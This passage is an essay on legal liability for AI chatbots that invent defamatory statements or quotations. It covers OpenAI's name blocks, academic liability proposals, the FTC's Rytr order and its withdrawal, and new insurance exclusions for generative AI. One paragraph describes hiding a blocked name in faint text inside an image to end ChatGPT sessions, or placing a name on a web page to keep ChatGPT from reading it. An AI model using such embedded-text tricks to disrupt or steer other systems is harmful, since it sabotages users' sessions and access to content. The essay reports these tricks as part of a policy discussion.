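In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A fixed filter stopped the model's output if one of the names appeared.

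Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI blocked in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements before his 28-day deadline expired. Turley, an American law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He had not sued and said OpenAI never contacted him. OpenAI did not explain why it blocked the names on the list, so the link to complaints is Ars Technica's inference. Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI by then, was not on the list.

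A block of this kind protects the company at little expense but burdens other people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The security researcher Riley Goodside found he could end a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in faint type inside an image, and a website owner might have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names. The blocks did not apply to the version of the model that OpenAI sells to other developers, so a deployer using it could still have published a falsehood about Hood.

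OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" within days. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name* reports that the company blamed a tool that had wrongly flagged the name for privacy protection. The other names still stopped the chatbot then.

### Who should pay?

The case for holding developers liable rests mainly on their control. A developer chooses the training data and can build one check that covers every user, whereas the gardener who asks about charcoal sees three sentences in quotation marks and has no reason to doubt them. The trial judge in Getty reasoned similarly when she held Stability responsible for watermarks its users had not wanted. A developer that had to pay for all the harm, including harm nobody discovered, would also pay for the check in the hypothetical example once the average harm exceeded a dollar.

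A developer cannot know what a deployer will do with an AI system's answer. Deloitte's staff knew that the Australian government would rely on their report, and they could have found the invented judicial quotation by searching the judge's orders. They also turned a private draft into a public document. Making deployers liable for what they publish gives them a reason to check it, and the developer could still be liable too. Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act already places liability mainly on whoever publishes the words.

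The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes limiting the AI company's liability much more tightly. A provider would be liable only for a specific factual allegation that nobody can trace to a source and that the user did not invite, and only after receiving a notice that identifies the exact prompt and output. The exception for invited falsehoods is reasonable, because a user who asks for an invented scandal knows it is invented. The notice requirement is much harder to defend, because a scientist who hears from a student that a chatbot misquoted her may be unable to obtain the prompt, while the company has the records.

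Volokh would also use notice, but less strictly. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he imagines a man who tells an AI company that its program attributes quotations to publications that never printed them. An employee could check the complaint and add the false statements to a list that a filter consults before the program shows an answer. If the company does nothing and the program keeps repeating them, the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness, which is enough for a libel claim even by a public figure. Volokh compares the company to a reporter who publishes an accusation without looking into the subject's denial.

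He concedes that the filter would sometimes block harmless sentences and miss reworded falsehoods, and he would require only reasonable steps. He would not make the company investigate an accusation that a credible source has made and the subject disputes. Quotations are easier to check, since an employee can search for them. His proposal is far more precise than blocking a person's name, and it shows that OpenAI had alternatives to ending the conversation.

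Notice, however, does little about falsehoods that nobody reports. In the hypothetical year, about 37 people would discover a false attribution. Handling their complaints would cost little and would leave nearly all of the other 365,000 untouched. A negligence rule could reach those, because a court could ask whether the company should have built a check in the first place. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of large models because it is general and flexible. But he is writing about physical injury, which victims usually notice.

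Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, would base liability on how the AI system is designed. They think it makes no sense to ask what an AI intended, and they worry that a rule based on knowledge would encourage companies not to find out what their models say. They would make a company liable for false speech only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing the risk, which would give companies that did follow them a safe harbour. One such practice would be for a search engine not to rely purely on generated text when it claims to identify things on the internet. They would use notice and takedown mainly for persistent results, such as text posted on a site, because most chatbot answers leave nothing to take down.

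They also predicted that companies under a negligence rule might spend more on warnings than on accuracy. The Walters ruling partly supports this prediction, since OpenAI won partly because of its warnings. A safe harbour that required quotation checks would instead reward better engineering, and it would help prevent errors that no victim would ever discover. But if the largest companies wrote the standards, they could define their existing practice as adequate, which is close to Eric Goldman's objection to the industry standard in Walters.

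All of these proposals have to avoid suppressing accurate speech. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn that strict liability might produce systems that say only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Such systems could conceal true information about a sexual predator. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh adds that an AI company cannot reliably tell public figures from private ones, so it might soften its answers about officials to avoid negligence claims by private figures. He also expects juries to make mistakes about complicated software, and thinks legal costs would hurt new companies more than OpenAI.

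Overblocking is a real danger, since a few complaints were probably enough to make ChatGPT refuse to discuss a Harvard professor. The risk is smaller for quotations than for other statements about people. A company can check a quotation against its source and, if it is fabricated, remove it and leave the rest of the answer. Accurate quotations will normally pass. Volokh argues on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that once defamation law required such checks, extending them to false light claims would probably discourage little more speech. That would help people whom a chatbot misquotes offensively without damaging their reputations. A rule that covered every disputed characterisation of a person would be much more likely to make chatbots refuse to discuss people.

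### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

A regulator could make up for some of the lawsuits that victims never bring, because it can act before the person named discovers the falsehood. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did something close to this with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. In December 2024 it voted three to two to approve a settlement that barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

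Most fake reviews don't misattribute statements to real people, because the customers are made up. The FTC's case against Rytr still matters because the agency was holding a toolmaker responsible for what its users might publish. A year later, the commission had a new majority and an instruction from the White House to look for orders that burdened AI. It withdrew the settlement by a 2-0 vote, with Rytr's consent.

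The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The commission found that none applied to the review-writing tool at issue. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, and the tool could also draft an honest review for a customer to edit. The order repeats the chairman's earlier objection that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

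The comparison with pencils works for a seller who asks Rytr for fake reviews, since the seller intends the deception. It works badly for a chatbot that misquotes a scientist to a user who wanted the truth, since the chatbot itself introduced the false quotation. The reasoning also does not obviously protect a company that puts experts' names on its own service, and the FTC says it will still pursue companies that use AI to deceive consumers. Even so, developers now have less reason to expect federal action over tools with a legitimate use, and private plaintiffs bear more of the burden of enforcement.

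### Insurance

Companies often rely on insurance to cover the cost of lawsuits, but insurers may now be leaving them to bear it. A general liability policy usually covers "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and invasion of privacy. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, made new optional exclusions available. One form excludes claims for personal and advertising injury, bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, and another excludes only the personal and advertising injury claims. The definition of generative AI is broad. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", it covers any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses".

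The exclusion forms matter most to ordinary businesses that deploy AI, since standard policies already exclude most personal and advertising injury claims against publishers and internet search or content providers. The insurer Berkley has a separate exclusion for other policies, including those that cover professional mistakes. It extends to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content produced by someone else, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A consulting firm with that exclusion could be uninsured if a subcontractor's report contained quotations invented by AI.

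Nobody yet knows how many policies will include these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's forms and that she expected rapid adoption. She also thought some insurers might cover AI for a higher premium, because customers who use AI everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it.

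Removing insurance coverage gives a solvent company a stronger reason to avoid lawsuits. It does little to change the incentives of a company like Lovo, which went bankrupt and could not have paid a large judgment. In 2023, Volokh worried that AI companies might be unable to buy liability insurance at all, which the richest could survive but their smaller rivals might not.

An insurer that charged extra for AI could offer a discount to customers who checked quotations, so those customers would benefit even if nobody sued them. But insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay. The imaginary chatbot's insurer would expect to pay $7,300 a year in damages, plus legal fees. Unless those fees were high, it would have no more reason than the developer to insist on a check costing $365,000.
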